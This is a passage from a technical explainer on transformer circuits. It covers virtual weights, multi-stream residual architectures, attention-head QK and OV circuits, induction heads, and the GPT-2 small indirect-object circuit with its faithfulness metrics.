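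This doesn't affect virtual weights, which are the same in any coordinates. If we rotated such a model, the unusually large values would spread over many coordinates and every connection would keep its strength. But these large values do mean that "no privileged basis" describes the architecture and not necessarily the trained weights. A coordinate with unusually large values may be worth investigating, but it needs the same tests as any other direction before it can count as a node.

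The most important objection for circuits is that a large virtual weight may have no effect. A neuron that responds to French text may have a strong connection to one that matters only in computer code, but the two may never be active together. Superposition makes such connections hard to avoid. In the earlier example, three features shared two dimensions, and any two had a dot product of −0.5. If one neuron writes along the "car" direction and a later one reads along "dog", the virtual weight between them is −0.5 even if the network doesn't use it. The 9.4 million virtual weights between two MLP layers of GPT-2 small all pass through 768 dimensions, so training can't set each one independently, and many are probably side effects of this kind.

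Virtual weights are therefore better evidence of which connections are possible than of which ones matter. Finding out which ones matter takes an experiment on real inputs, and a virtual connection has no activation of its own to ablate. Elhage and colleagues found a way around this for paths through several attention heads in a small model with no MLP layers:

1. They run the model and save how each head divides its attention. In all later runs, they hold these shares fixed.
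2. They run it again without adding the heads' outputs to the stream, but save those outputs. Only the direct path from the embedding reaches the logits.
3. They run it a third time, adding the outputs saved in step 2 and saving the new ones. The logits now also include paths through a single head.
4. Another run with the outputs saved in step 3 adds the paths through two heads.

The improvement in the model's predictions from one run to the next shows how much the newly added paths matter. In the paper's two-layer model, paths through two heads added little. The paper tested this because many connections that look unimportant individually could still matter together. The method fixes where heads attend, so the result covers only the information they copy. The paper also warns that paths through two heads may be more important in larger models.

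### Directions that many components read

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a large model's components respond to one set of directions in the stream. They worked at Anthropic, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from a weakness of the logit lens, which assumes that every layer represents information in the same way and gives unreadable results in early layers.

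Gurnee and colleagues' replacement, the Jacobian lens, takes the later layers into account. They calculate how a small change to the stream at one layer affects the final stream at the same position and all later ones, then average this effect over positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying the resulting matrix by the model's final matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the stream in that direction roughly makes the model more likely to produce the token now or later. They use "J-space" for everything that can be made by adding a small number of these directions in positive amounts.

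Unlike the subspaces described above, the J-space does not have its own share of the dimensions. There are more tokens than dimensions, and the J-space directions together may span the entire stream. Only a limited number of these directions are active at once. In the middle layers, about 25 were active at a typical position, and they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the stream beyond what random directions would explain.

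Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly MLP layers read different directions by feeding single directions into the next MLP layer and recording the size of its output. In the middle layers, J-space directions produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. The directions along which the previous layer's neurons write produced outputs about as large as those from random directions. In a separate analysis of individual neurons, they found that directions close to the J-space also connect more strongly, and to more neurons.

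Some of this probably results from the method itself, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the final stream, and that effect passes through the same MLP layers that the team then tested. The test also feeds in each direction alone, whereas a real stream contains much else. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the response may depend on context.

The results for attention heads are more specific because they identify which components pass the information on. Gurnee and colleagues scored each head on how much it amplifies the J-space directions and how faithfully it copies each one, then selected the top 1% of heads in the middle layers. As a control, they rotated the J-space directions, which preserves the angles among them and changes only their relation to the model's weights. The heads that scored best on the rotated directions did much worse than those selected for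 the real ones, so the result depends on how the directions line up with the heads' matrices.

Zeroing the selected heads changed the model's top prediction at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads from the same layers. But on a task where the experimenters insert a concept into the activations and the model has to report it, zeroing the selected heads cut the success rate from 54% to 9%, while zeroing random heads did no harm. This is good evidence that the selected heads carry the concepts to where the model uses them. It doesn't provide a full list of the components that write or read each concept, which we would need to describe the circuit for any particular answer.

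### Models with more than one stream

The derivation assumes a single stream to which every layer adds with the same weight, but some recent models don't have one. *Hyper-Connections* (2024) introduced a design with several parallel streams. The two V4 models that DeepSeek released in April 2026 use a later version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (DeepSeek, 2026). According to Raschka, a writer on model architectures, both have four streams, as does the later V4.1-Flash. In V4-Flash each stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the four streams give the model four times as much room to store information at each position as a single stream would. Each layer still reads only 4,096 numbers, which are a weighted sum of the four streams.

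*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the rule for updating the streams. If *X* holds the four streams as rows and *F* is the layer's computation, the new streams are

*BX* + *C F*(*AX*)

Here, *A* contains the four weights the layer uses to read the streams, *C* contains the four it uses to write to them, and *B* is a 4 × 4 matrix that mixes the old streams. All three depend partly on the input.

These weights apply to whole streams, not individual coordinates, so every old virtual weight between an earlier layer and a later one is multiplied by the same number. That number is the product, in order, of the earlier layer's *C*, each *B* in between, and the later layer's *A*. Suppose there are two streams, and component B writes only to the first. One mixing step keeps 90% of each stream in place and moves 10% to the other. If the old virtual weight from B to a neuron is 2, it becomes 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 when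 the neuron reads only the first stream, and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 when it reads only the second. The numbers could differ on another input.

In DeepSeek's version, the entries of *B* can't be negative, and each row and column must add up to 1. These constraints are meant to stop signals from growing out of control over many layers, but they also ensure that mixing never changes the total across the streams. Information still persists as it does in a single stream, though it may move between streams.

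How much the extra number varies in practice depends on what the model has learned. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined V4-Flash and found that a typical layer uses about two of the four streams, with different streams dominant at different depths. They then replaced the mixing matrices and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text:

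| Change to V4-Flash | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 41% |
| Each mixing matrix in layers 0–21 fixed at its average | 0.2% |
| Only the three largest reading or writing weights kept | at most 2.7% |
| Only the two largest kept | 12–14% |

The mixing in the early layers is essential, but it hardly needs to vary with the input. Researchers could therefore probably get useful virtual weights by using the average mixing matrices in the first half of the model and ignoring mixing in the second half. They would also need the reading and writing weights, which vary more, although most tokens in a passage share the same dominant stream at a given layer. Smaller models may be simpler. Zhao and colleagues cite work on models of 120 and 360 million parameters in which one stream dominated.

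With Attention Residuals, each layer reads a weighted average of the embedding and the earlier outputs instead of their sum, as *Depth Memory* (2026) explains. The weights add up to 1 and depend on the token. The virtual weight between two layers is then multiplied by the weight the later layer gives to the earlier one. In the example, the virtual weight of 2 becomes 1.8 if the reader gives B a weight of 0.9, and 0.2 if the reader gives B a weight of 0.1. A layer can therefore ignore an earlier output without another component deleting it, and a later layer can still read that output at nearly full strength.

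Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses this design (Kimi, 2026). Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* says that its developer, Moonshot, released the weights in July 2026. Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so another version groups layers into blocks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with blocks of eight layers, counting attention and feed-forward layers separately. Outputs within a block add up as usual, and later blocks can only apply a single weight to the whole sum.

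*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) observes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly to several. Patching and ablation adapt fairly easily, since they only require replacing activations and measuring the result. Reading edges off the weights is harder, because the strength of an edge now varies with the input. Elhage and colleagues had the same problem with attention heads, whose attention to each position changes with every prompt. They held the attention fixed and analysed the rest as a linear function.

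## Attention heads as readers and writers

An attention head is a linear function of the residual stream when its attention pattern is held fixed, so a few matrices are enough to describe it. Most code runs all the heads of a layer together, so it isn't obvious that a head is a separate part of the network.

### Why heads add

In the usual description of a transformer, each head in a layer computes a short list of numbers at every token position. The layer joins these lists end to end and multiplies the result by one output matrix. In GPT-2 small, each layer has twelve heads that compute 64 numbers each, and the output matrix mixes all 768.

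Elhage and colleagues separate the heads again by cutting the output matrix into blocks of columns, one per head. Suppose a layer's two heads supply one number each, 3 and 2, and the output matrix has columns (1, 2) and (4, −1). Multiplying the joined list (3, 2) by the matrix gives (3 × 1 + 2 × 4, 3 × 2 + 2 × (−1)) = (11, 4). Multiplying each number by its own column gives (3, 6) and (8, −2), which also add up to (11, 4). The code joins the lists only because one large multiplication runs faster than several small ones.

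Each head adds its own vector to the residual stream, and no head uses the output of another head in the same layer. A head can therefore be treated as a node in a circuit, though one computation may involve several heads.

Adding the outputs of two attention heads can be enough to solve a task. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the Mary-and-John sentences, such as "John Mary Mary", where the answer is the name that occurs once. A model with one head gave each name a probability of about 0.5. A model with two heads in a single layer got every sequence right. One head wrote mostly along the sum of the two names' directions, and the other mostly along the right name's direction minus the wrong one's, so adding them cancelled the wrong name. The training data included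 all 60 possible sequences, so the experiment doesn't show that this solution would work on new ones.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head has four matrices, for queries (*Q*), keys (*K*), values (*V*) and output (*O*). At the current position *i*, the head multiplies the stream *x*ᵢ by *Q* to get a query. At every position *j* up to and including *i*, it multiplies the stream *x*ⱼ by *K* to get a key. The dot product of the query and the key is the attention score:

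score(*i*, *j*) = *x*ᵢᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Kx*ⱼ

The model divides the scores by a constant (8 in GPT-2 small) and turns them into attention shares in the same way that it turns logits into probabilities. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the share that position *i* gives to position *j*, the head's output at *i* is the sum over all *j* of

*a*ᵢⱼ *OVx*ⱼ

The four matrices appear only in pairs. The QK matrix, *Q*ᵀ*K*, determines where the head reads, and the OV matrix, *OV*, determines what it then writes. The individual matrices are partly arbitrary, because doubling every entry of *Q* and halving every entry of *K* would change every query and key without changing any score.

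This separation can cause errors. Elhage and colleagues studied models with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, where each head can only learn patterns of three tokens, which they call skip-trigrams: an earlier token, the current one and the next. For example, a head might raise the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and the logit of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK matrix makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV matrix raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". But the OV matrix acts on "keep" alone, whichever token attends to it, so the head must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and the logit of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

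### A second meaning of "circuit"

To read such patterns from the weights, Elhage and colleagues extend both matrices until they start and end at tokens. If *E* is the embedding matrix and *U* is the matrix that produces the logits, the products are

- *E*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*KE*, the "QK circuit", which gives an attention score for every pair of tokens
- *UOVE*, the "OV circuit", which gives the effect on every logit of attending to each token.

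Here, "circuit" means a product of weight matrices along a path through the model. Writing one down doesn't require naming features, choosing a behaviour or running the model on a dataset. Every head, even one with random weights, has a QK circuit and an OV circuit. The curve circuit in InceptionV1 was a hypothesis about how the network detects curves, and experiments could have refuted it. An OV circuit follows from the architecture, so experiments can't refute it, but it doesn't explain anything until someone finds a pattern in its entries.

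Usage also varies within this second meaning. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use "OV circuit" for the matrix *OV* alone and "full OV circuit" for the path from token to logits.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each of these products has around 2.5 billion entries, which makes patterns difficult to find. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a large database, because they know what each entry means but there are far too many for a person to keep in mind. One simple pattern they did find is that ten of the twelve heads in one of their models mostly copy, raising the logit of whatever token they attend to.

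### Expanding a two-layer model into paths

A second attention layer reads what the first one wrote. Suppose a model has one head in each layer and no MLP layers, and researchers have frozen the attention patterns, so that the heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ are linear. Each layer passes the stream on and adds its head's output, so the logits are

*U*(1 + *h*₂)(1 + *h*₁)*E* = *UE* + *Uh*₁*E* + *Uh*₂*E* + *Uh*₂*h*₁*E*

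Each term on the right is one path from the input tokens to the logits:

- *UE* is the direct path, which involves no head.
- *Uh*₁*E* passes through the first-layer head only.
- *Uh*₂*E* passes through the second-layer head only, which reads the embedding straight from the stream.
- *Uh*₂*h*₁*E* passes through both, with the second head moving on what the first head wrote.

A two-layer model with twelve heads per layer has 169 paths: 1 that passes through no heads, 12 through only a first-layer head, 12 through only a second-layer head, and 144 through one head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues measured how much each group improved such a model's predictions and found that the paths through only a second-layer head improved them most.

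Frozen patterns hide the reason why a second-layer head attends where it does. To recover it, Elhage and colleagues expand the attention scores as well. If *x* is the embedding and *y* is what the first layer added, the score between positions *i* and *j* is

(*x*ᵢ + *y*ᵢ)ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*K*(*x*ⱼ + *y*ⱼ)

which multiplies out into four terms. The term with *x* on both sides is an ordinary comparison of two tokens, as in a one-layer model. In the others, the first layer has contributed to the query, to the key or to both. The terms add up exactly, but only as scores. The conversion into shares is nonlinear, so researchers can't divide up an attention share in the same way.

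### Q-, K- and V-composition

Two heads compose when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. There are three ways of doing this, because a head has three matrices that read from the stream. With the earlier head's matrices marked 1 and the later head's marked 2:

| Type | What the earlier head's output changes | Product of the two heads' matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | The later head's query, and so what it matches | *K*₂ᵀ*Q*₂*O*₁*V*₁ |
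| K-composition | The later head's keys, and so which positions match | *Q*₂ᵀ*K*₂*O*₁*V*₁ |
| V-composition | The information that the later head moves | *O*₂*V*₂*O*₁*V*₁ |

These products play the same role for heads as virtual weights do for neurons. To summarise each one in a single number, Elhage and colleagues take its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and divide by the norms of the two heads' own matrices. For K-composition, the composition score is

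‖*Q*₂ᵀ*K*₂*O*₁*V*₁‖ / (‖*Q*₂ᵀ*K*₂‖ ‖*O*₁*V*₁‖)

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the earlier head's OV matrix keeps only the first coordinate. The score is 1 if the later head's matrix keeps only the first coordinate, 0 if it keeps only the second, and 1/√2 (about 0.71) if it keeps both. Random matrices also overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shape.

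"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that the only substantial composition in its two-layer model was K-composition between some second-layer heads and a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. Most heads didn't seem to compose at all.

Olah later published a correction because the software behind this figure had a bug that changed the order of the matrices in each product to save time. Changing *AB* to *BA* never affects the eigenvalues, but it can affect the norm. If *A* has a 1 in the top left corner and *B* has a 1 in the top right corner, with zeros everywhere else, *AB* has a norm of 1 and *BA* has a norm of 0. The faulty score responded strongly when the later head built its query from the subspace that the earlier head moved data into, but it filtered out other kinds of composition.

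The corrected figure still shows the strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows other composition. Mainly, two of the second-layer heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The model is therefore more complex than the 2021 text suggests, although the bug affected no other figure.

All three types occur in a full-sized model with MLP layers. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, ran GPT-2 small on 100 of the Mary-and-John sentences. They fixed the attention shares and the MLP activations at the values from each run, then traced credit for each head's output backwards, separately through its queries, keys and values. Wang and colleagues had already found several connections between heads on this task by patching, and the tracing recovered them in the expected places:

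| Later heads | Earlier heads | Input | Median rank among earlier heads | Share of cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the right name | Suppress the repeated name | Queries | 1 | 100% |
| Copy the right name | Suppress the repeated name | Keys | 10 | 48% |
| Continue repeated sequences | Attend to the previous token | Keys | 3 | 98% |
| Suppress the repeated name | Detect duplicate tokens | Values | 1 | 95% |

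The first two rows involve the same pair of roles, so the connection is specific to the queries. The ranking leaves out the first layer because Chen and colleagues found that first-layer components received high credit on every prompt, including prompts with no repeated name. A component can contribute a lot to an answer without being responsible for what is distinctive about it.

### Induction heads

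The second-layer heads in the 2021 model that rely on K-composition are induction heads, which continue sequences that have occurred before. Barez and colleagues use the example ABCAB, where each letter is a token and the model should predict C.

The head has to find the earlier B and copy the token after it. A head that matched only on B would attend to position 2 or the current position, and copy B. Labeling each position with the token before it solves this problem. The scores in the table are invented and already divided by a constant.

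| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Label from the previous-token head | none | A | B | C | A |
| Score against the query at position 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention share | 1.7% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head copies each token into the position after it. Position 3 now holds both C and the label "B came before".
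2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the current token, B.
3. Its key matrix reads the labels instead of the tokens themselves, which is the K-composition. Only position 3 matches.
4. Its OV matrix copies the token at position 3. If full attention to a token adds 10 to that token's logit, C gains 9.3, while A and B gain about 0.3 each.

An attention map of the induction head would show position 5 attending to position 3 and almost nothing else. The B at position 2, which makes the match possible, gets 1.7% of the attention. The map correctly shows which token the head copies, but not how the head found it. Elhage and colleagues take this as a warning about attention maps in general.

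A single layer can't do this. Before any layer has run, position 3 contains nothing about B, so a first-layer head can't detect that C followed B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the same reason. In the experiments in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), single-layer models failed a task of this kind. Two-layer models developed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, just as the loss dropped.

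#### Evidence from the weights

If this account is right, the K-composition term, *E*ᵀ*Q*₂ᵀ*K*₂*O*₁*V*₁*E*, should give high scores when the current token and the labelled token are the same, and the OV circuit, *UO*₂*V*₂*E*, should raise the logit of the token it reads. Elhage and colleagues test both predictions using the eigenvalues of these matrix products. A positive eigenvalue of the OV circuit means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but for the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both products were overwhelmingly positive.

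The team had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, but the test still adds information. The composition score measures only the size of a product, and a large product could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. However, the test captures copying only on average, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. In *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), one induction head tended to raise the logit of the token it attended to, but only about one in five tokens in the vocabulary got the top logit when the head attended to them.

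Elhage and colleagues also gave their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help there, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions. This is strong evidence for the matching half of the account. The other half, what the head writes, comes from the OV matrix. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which looks for the training examples behind a head's behaviour, found that a score based only on matching worked less well than one that also covered what the head writes.

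#### Variations on the mechanism

The two-head version is minimal. In other two-layer models, some heads match more than one earlier token by using a first-layer head that attends further back. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLP layers.

The type of composition can also change. *Induction in Both Directions* examines models that fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. The current position contains only a mask, so it has no token to form a query from. The first layer also has to copy a neighbouring token into that position, and the heads use Q-composition as well as K-composition.

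*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the same two-layer circuit can produce smoothed estimates, similar to those in older statistical language models, and that it reduces to strict matching and exact counting only when the attention weights are large. In the table above, the 7% of attention that goes elsewhere gives A and B a small probability, which may be sensible when a sequence has occurred only once.

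### Virtual attention heads

In V-composition, the two heads together act as a kind of attention head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is *O*₂*V*₂*O*₁*V*₁. For example, if two heads in successive layers both attend to the previous token and copy what they find, together they move information two positions forward, as a single head would if it attended two tokens back. Q- and K-composition don't simplify in this way, because they change where a head attends instead of chaining two movements.

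*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) explains why a virtual head can't easily replace the induction mechanism. In the sequence ABCAB, the later head would have to attend from position 5 to the earlier B at position 2 and pick up C there. But a head can only read from its own position and earlier ones, so no first-layer head could have moved C from position 3 back to position 2.

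Virtual heads make it hard to count a transformer's components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair could act as a virtual head. Chains of three add another 380,160. Elhage and colleagues suspect that models use some of these for small jobs that don't justify a whole head, such as noting whether a text is in the first person. For instance, they often saw heads that attend one token back, but not heads that attend two tokens back.

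The two heads in a virtual head can be treated as one unit because neither alone determines what information moves or where it comes from. They can also be treated as separate units, since each does work outside the pair. Any later head can read what the earlier head wrote, so ablating the earlier head disrupts every virtual head that includes it. Ablating the later head also removes whatever it contributes by reading directly from the embedding. Isolating the pair therefore requires intervening on the connection between the two heads.

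Paths through two heads mattered little in the 2021 two-layer model, so they could be set aside there. But Chen and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the heads that suppress the repeated name depend on V-composition. Circuit diagrams usually show this as two nodes joined by an edge labelled V, which is accurate as long as readers don't assume that each node has a complete function of its own.

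### Testing measures based on weights

If composition scores reliably identified the heads that work together, researchers could draw much of a circuit without running the model. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) tested whether the scores do this and proposed an alternative in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*.

One objection to the composition score is that a few strong directions can dominate it. Suppose an earlier head writes with strength 10 along one axis and 1 along a second. Later head A reads with strength 10 along the first axis and 1 along a third, while later head B reads with strength 1 along the first axis and 10 along the second. The earlier head's composition score is 0.99 with A and 0.14 with B, although it shares only one axis with A and two with B.

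The projection kernel measures how much two subspaces overlap, regardless of strength. The calculation starts with the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, then repeatedly takes the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of these angles. In the example, it is 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second. For two heads in GPT-2 small, it can range from 0 to 64, and two random subspaces would score about 5.3.

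Ignoring strength isn't obviously an improvement. If the stream varies mostly along the first axis, the pair with the higher composition score does pass on more information. The weights alone can't show which measure is better, so Yamagiwa and colleagues compared both with the results of earlier experiments on the Mary-and-John task. They selected 36 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, each of which had a known role in that task or scored highly as a previous-token or induction head. They then checked whether each measure's highest-scoring pairs contained those heads. In the table, a perfect result is 1, and a random ranking for GPT-2 small should get roughly 0.25, the share of heads selected.

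| Model | Connection | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Output to query | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| | Output to key | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| | Output to value | 0.289 | 0.215 |
| BLOOM-560M | Output to query | 0.358 | 0.151 |
| | Output to key | 0.283 | 0.157 |
| | Output to value | 0.164 | 0.114 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Output to query | 0.247 | 0.140 |
| | Output to key | 0.369 | 0.275 |
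| | Output to value | 0.137 | 0.156 |

The projection kernel does better in eight of the nine comparisons, but it is far from reliable, and for values in GPT-2 small it barely improves on chance. Two other similarity measures did better there, at 0.409 and 0.428. The kernel and the composition score agree closely across all pairs of heads, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19 among the pairs that either measure placed in its top 3%. The two measures therefore disagree most about the strongest connections, which are the ones a circuit diagram would include.

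In a two-layer model without MLP layers, the kernel was high for only two pairs of heads, each joining a previous-token head to the strongest induction head. The composition score identified one of these pairs but was also relatively high for many others. In GPT-2 small, the kernel also linked previous-token heads to induction heads, but only one of its top 20 output-to-value connections joined two heads with known roles. The kernel's diagram therefore misses most of the V-composition that Chen and colleagues traced on real prompts.

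One possible reason is that two heads may communicate through only a few of their 64 dimensions, which would hardly affect a measure of total overlap. *Talking Heads* (2024) splits the composition score into separate parts and reports that this recovers the Mary-and-John circuit from the weights.

The comparison may also underrate both measures, because it counts a strong connection as a mistake if the heads have no known role in this one task, even if they work together on another. The kernel showed that one such head, the eighth in the fifth layer of GPT-2 small, has strong connections to many others. This head attends mostly to its own position. It can relay information from earlier layers to later ones, but the residual stream already does that, and Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open what the head contributes.

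Measures that use activations have done well on a different test. Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component affects later attention scores and MLP inputs on 1,000 sentences, then removed its output from the inputs of later layers. Across models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation within each layer between the score and the damage from removal was between 0.72 and 0.96. The test measures a component's total influence on later layers, so it doesn't show that the individual edges are right.

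### MLP layers

Elhage and colleagues describe the absence of MLP layers as a major weakness of their work. In a standard transformer, these layers hold about two thirds of the parameters. If the stream has *d* dimensions, the four attention matrices of a layer have 4*d*² entries, and an MLP layer with four neurons per dimension has 8*d*². Attention circuits can probably explain less than the remaining third of a model, because many heads read from MLP layers or write to them.

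Path expansion stops working at an MLP layer, even with attention frozen, because the nonlinear function makes each neuron's output depend on all its inputs together. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by also freezing how active each neuron is, which produces a separate set of connections for each prompt.

Elhage and colleagues expected that understanding MLP layers would require returning to the neuron-by-neuron method used on InceptionV1, but they had little success with it. Most of the neurons they could interpret were about 5% of the way through the model, and these often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

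## Circuits as sets of components and connections

Researchers can treat a whole MLP layer as a single node and test what depends on it, even when they can't read the layer's computation from its weights. Much of the work on circuits in language models takes this approach, with attention heads, MLP layers, the embedding and the final logits as nodes. An edge from one node to another means that the second reads what the first wrote to the residual stream.

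### Counting the edges of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 158 nodes of this kind. A head reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values, so an earlier node can have three edges to the same head, one for each type of composition.

At the start of layer *l* (counting from 1), the residual stream contains the embedding and the outputs of 13 nodes from each earlier layer, for a total of 1 + 13(*l* − 1) outputs to read.

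- **Edges into heads.** Each layer has 12 heads with three inputs each, so layer *l* adds 36 × (1 + 13(*l* − 1)) edges. That is 36 edges in the first layer and 5,184 in the last. The sum over all twelve layers is 36 × (12 + 13 × 66) = 31,320.
- **Edges into MLP layers.** An MLP layer also reads the 12 heads of its own layer, so it has 13*l* edges. The sum is 13 × 78 = 1,014.
- **Edges into the output.** The output reads the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, which gives 157 edges.

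The total is 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491 edges, which agrees with the rounded figure of 32,000 that Conmy and colleagues give for the model. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) also counts roughly 32,000 edges for a graph with 158 nodes and separate queries, keys and values.

If each head had a single input, there would be only 10,440 edges into heads and 11,611 in all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists 11,467 edges for Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads. That count is 144 lower because Pythia models compute the heads and MLP of each layer in parallel, so there are no edges from heads to the MLP in the same layer.

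### The Mary-and-John circuit

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". A model can solve it by finding all the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The researchers looked for heads that carry out these steps, using sentences made by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

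They started from the logits and worked backwards. At each stage, they searched for heads that directly affect the heads they had already found. Ordinary activation patching can't isolate direct effects, because a change to one head also reaches the output through every later head that reads it. The team therefore introduced path patching, which tests the connection from one head (the sender) to one later input (the receiver). It uses the original sentence and a copy with three unrelated names:

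1. Run the model on both sentences and save every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output from the altered sentence, holding every other head at its original output. Save the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved one. Everything after the receiver responds normally.

If the logit difference falls sharply, the direct connection carries information that the answer depends on. Because step 2 recomputes the MLP layers, a "direct" connection can still pass through them. An edge between two heads in Wang and colleagues' diagram can therefore include one or more MLP layers that the diagram doesn't show.

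The search produced 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | How the team found them |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Patching their path to the logits lowers the logit difference |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Patching the same path raises it |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | They affect the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | They affect the S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
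| Induction heads | 4 | They affect the S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | They affect the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers | 8 | They affect the logits once the name movers are gone |

Path patching shows which heads affect which others, but not what each head does, so the team ran further tests on each class. On average, the name movers gave 59% of their attention to the right name. To check that they copy names in general, the team applied each head's OV matrix to the residual stream at the position of a name and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers also attend to the names but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

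The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") attend mainly to the second "John". When the team patched their path to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Two experiments showed that the S-inhibition heads pass on both which name to avoid and where it occurs, and that position has the larger effect. In the first, the team replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. In the second, they used sentences where the first two names had swapped places but "John" was still the repeated one. The logit difference fell to −0.99, so the model now gave the wrong name the higher logit.

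The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. An induction head normally helps to continue a repeated sequence, but in this circuit the S-inhibition heads use its output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues didn't work out how this happens. Still, the example shows that a head's role in one circuit may differ from its known role elsewhere.

To the team's surprise, ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. The team classified eight of these as backup name movers, choosing those with the largest effects that weren't already in another class. They suspect that the model learned to compensate because its training included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

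This circuit's share of the model depends on what we count. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues count each head only at the token position where it acts, which makes the circuit 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Conmy and colleagues translated the circuit into 1,041 edges, or 3.2% of the model's 32,491.

With the MLP layers intact and everything else outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the behaviour. Ablating any single MLP layer other than the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The 87% therefore depends on MLP computations that the circuit doesn't explain.

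The team also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the sentence, GPT-2 small gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect, so the added length wasn't the cause. The team acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

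### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Suppose the full model has an average logit difference of 4.0, the model with everything ablated has 0.5, and the circuit on its own has 3.3. Faithfulness is the share of the difference between the first two that the circuit preserves:

(3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8

An empty circuit scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Khadka's score has the same end points. Wang and colleagues don't subtract the value with everything ablated, so their method would give 3.3 / 4.0 = 0.825 here. Percentages from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

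An average can also hide large errors on individual sentences. If the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 on each of two sentences, a circuit with differences of 0.6 and 6.0 still averages 3.3. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who found that the Mary-and-John circuit can fail systematically on ordinary inputs.

Faithfulness also fails to detect missing backups. Suppose that either of two heads, A and B, is enough for the full 4.0, and that the logit difference falls to 0.5 only when both are gone. A circuit with A alone has a faithfulness of 1, although the model also uses B. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second criterion, completeness. If *F* is the average logit difference, *M* the model and *C* the circuit, then for every set *K* of nodes in the circuit,

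|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

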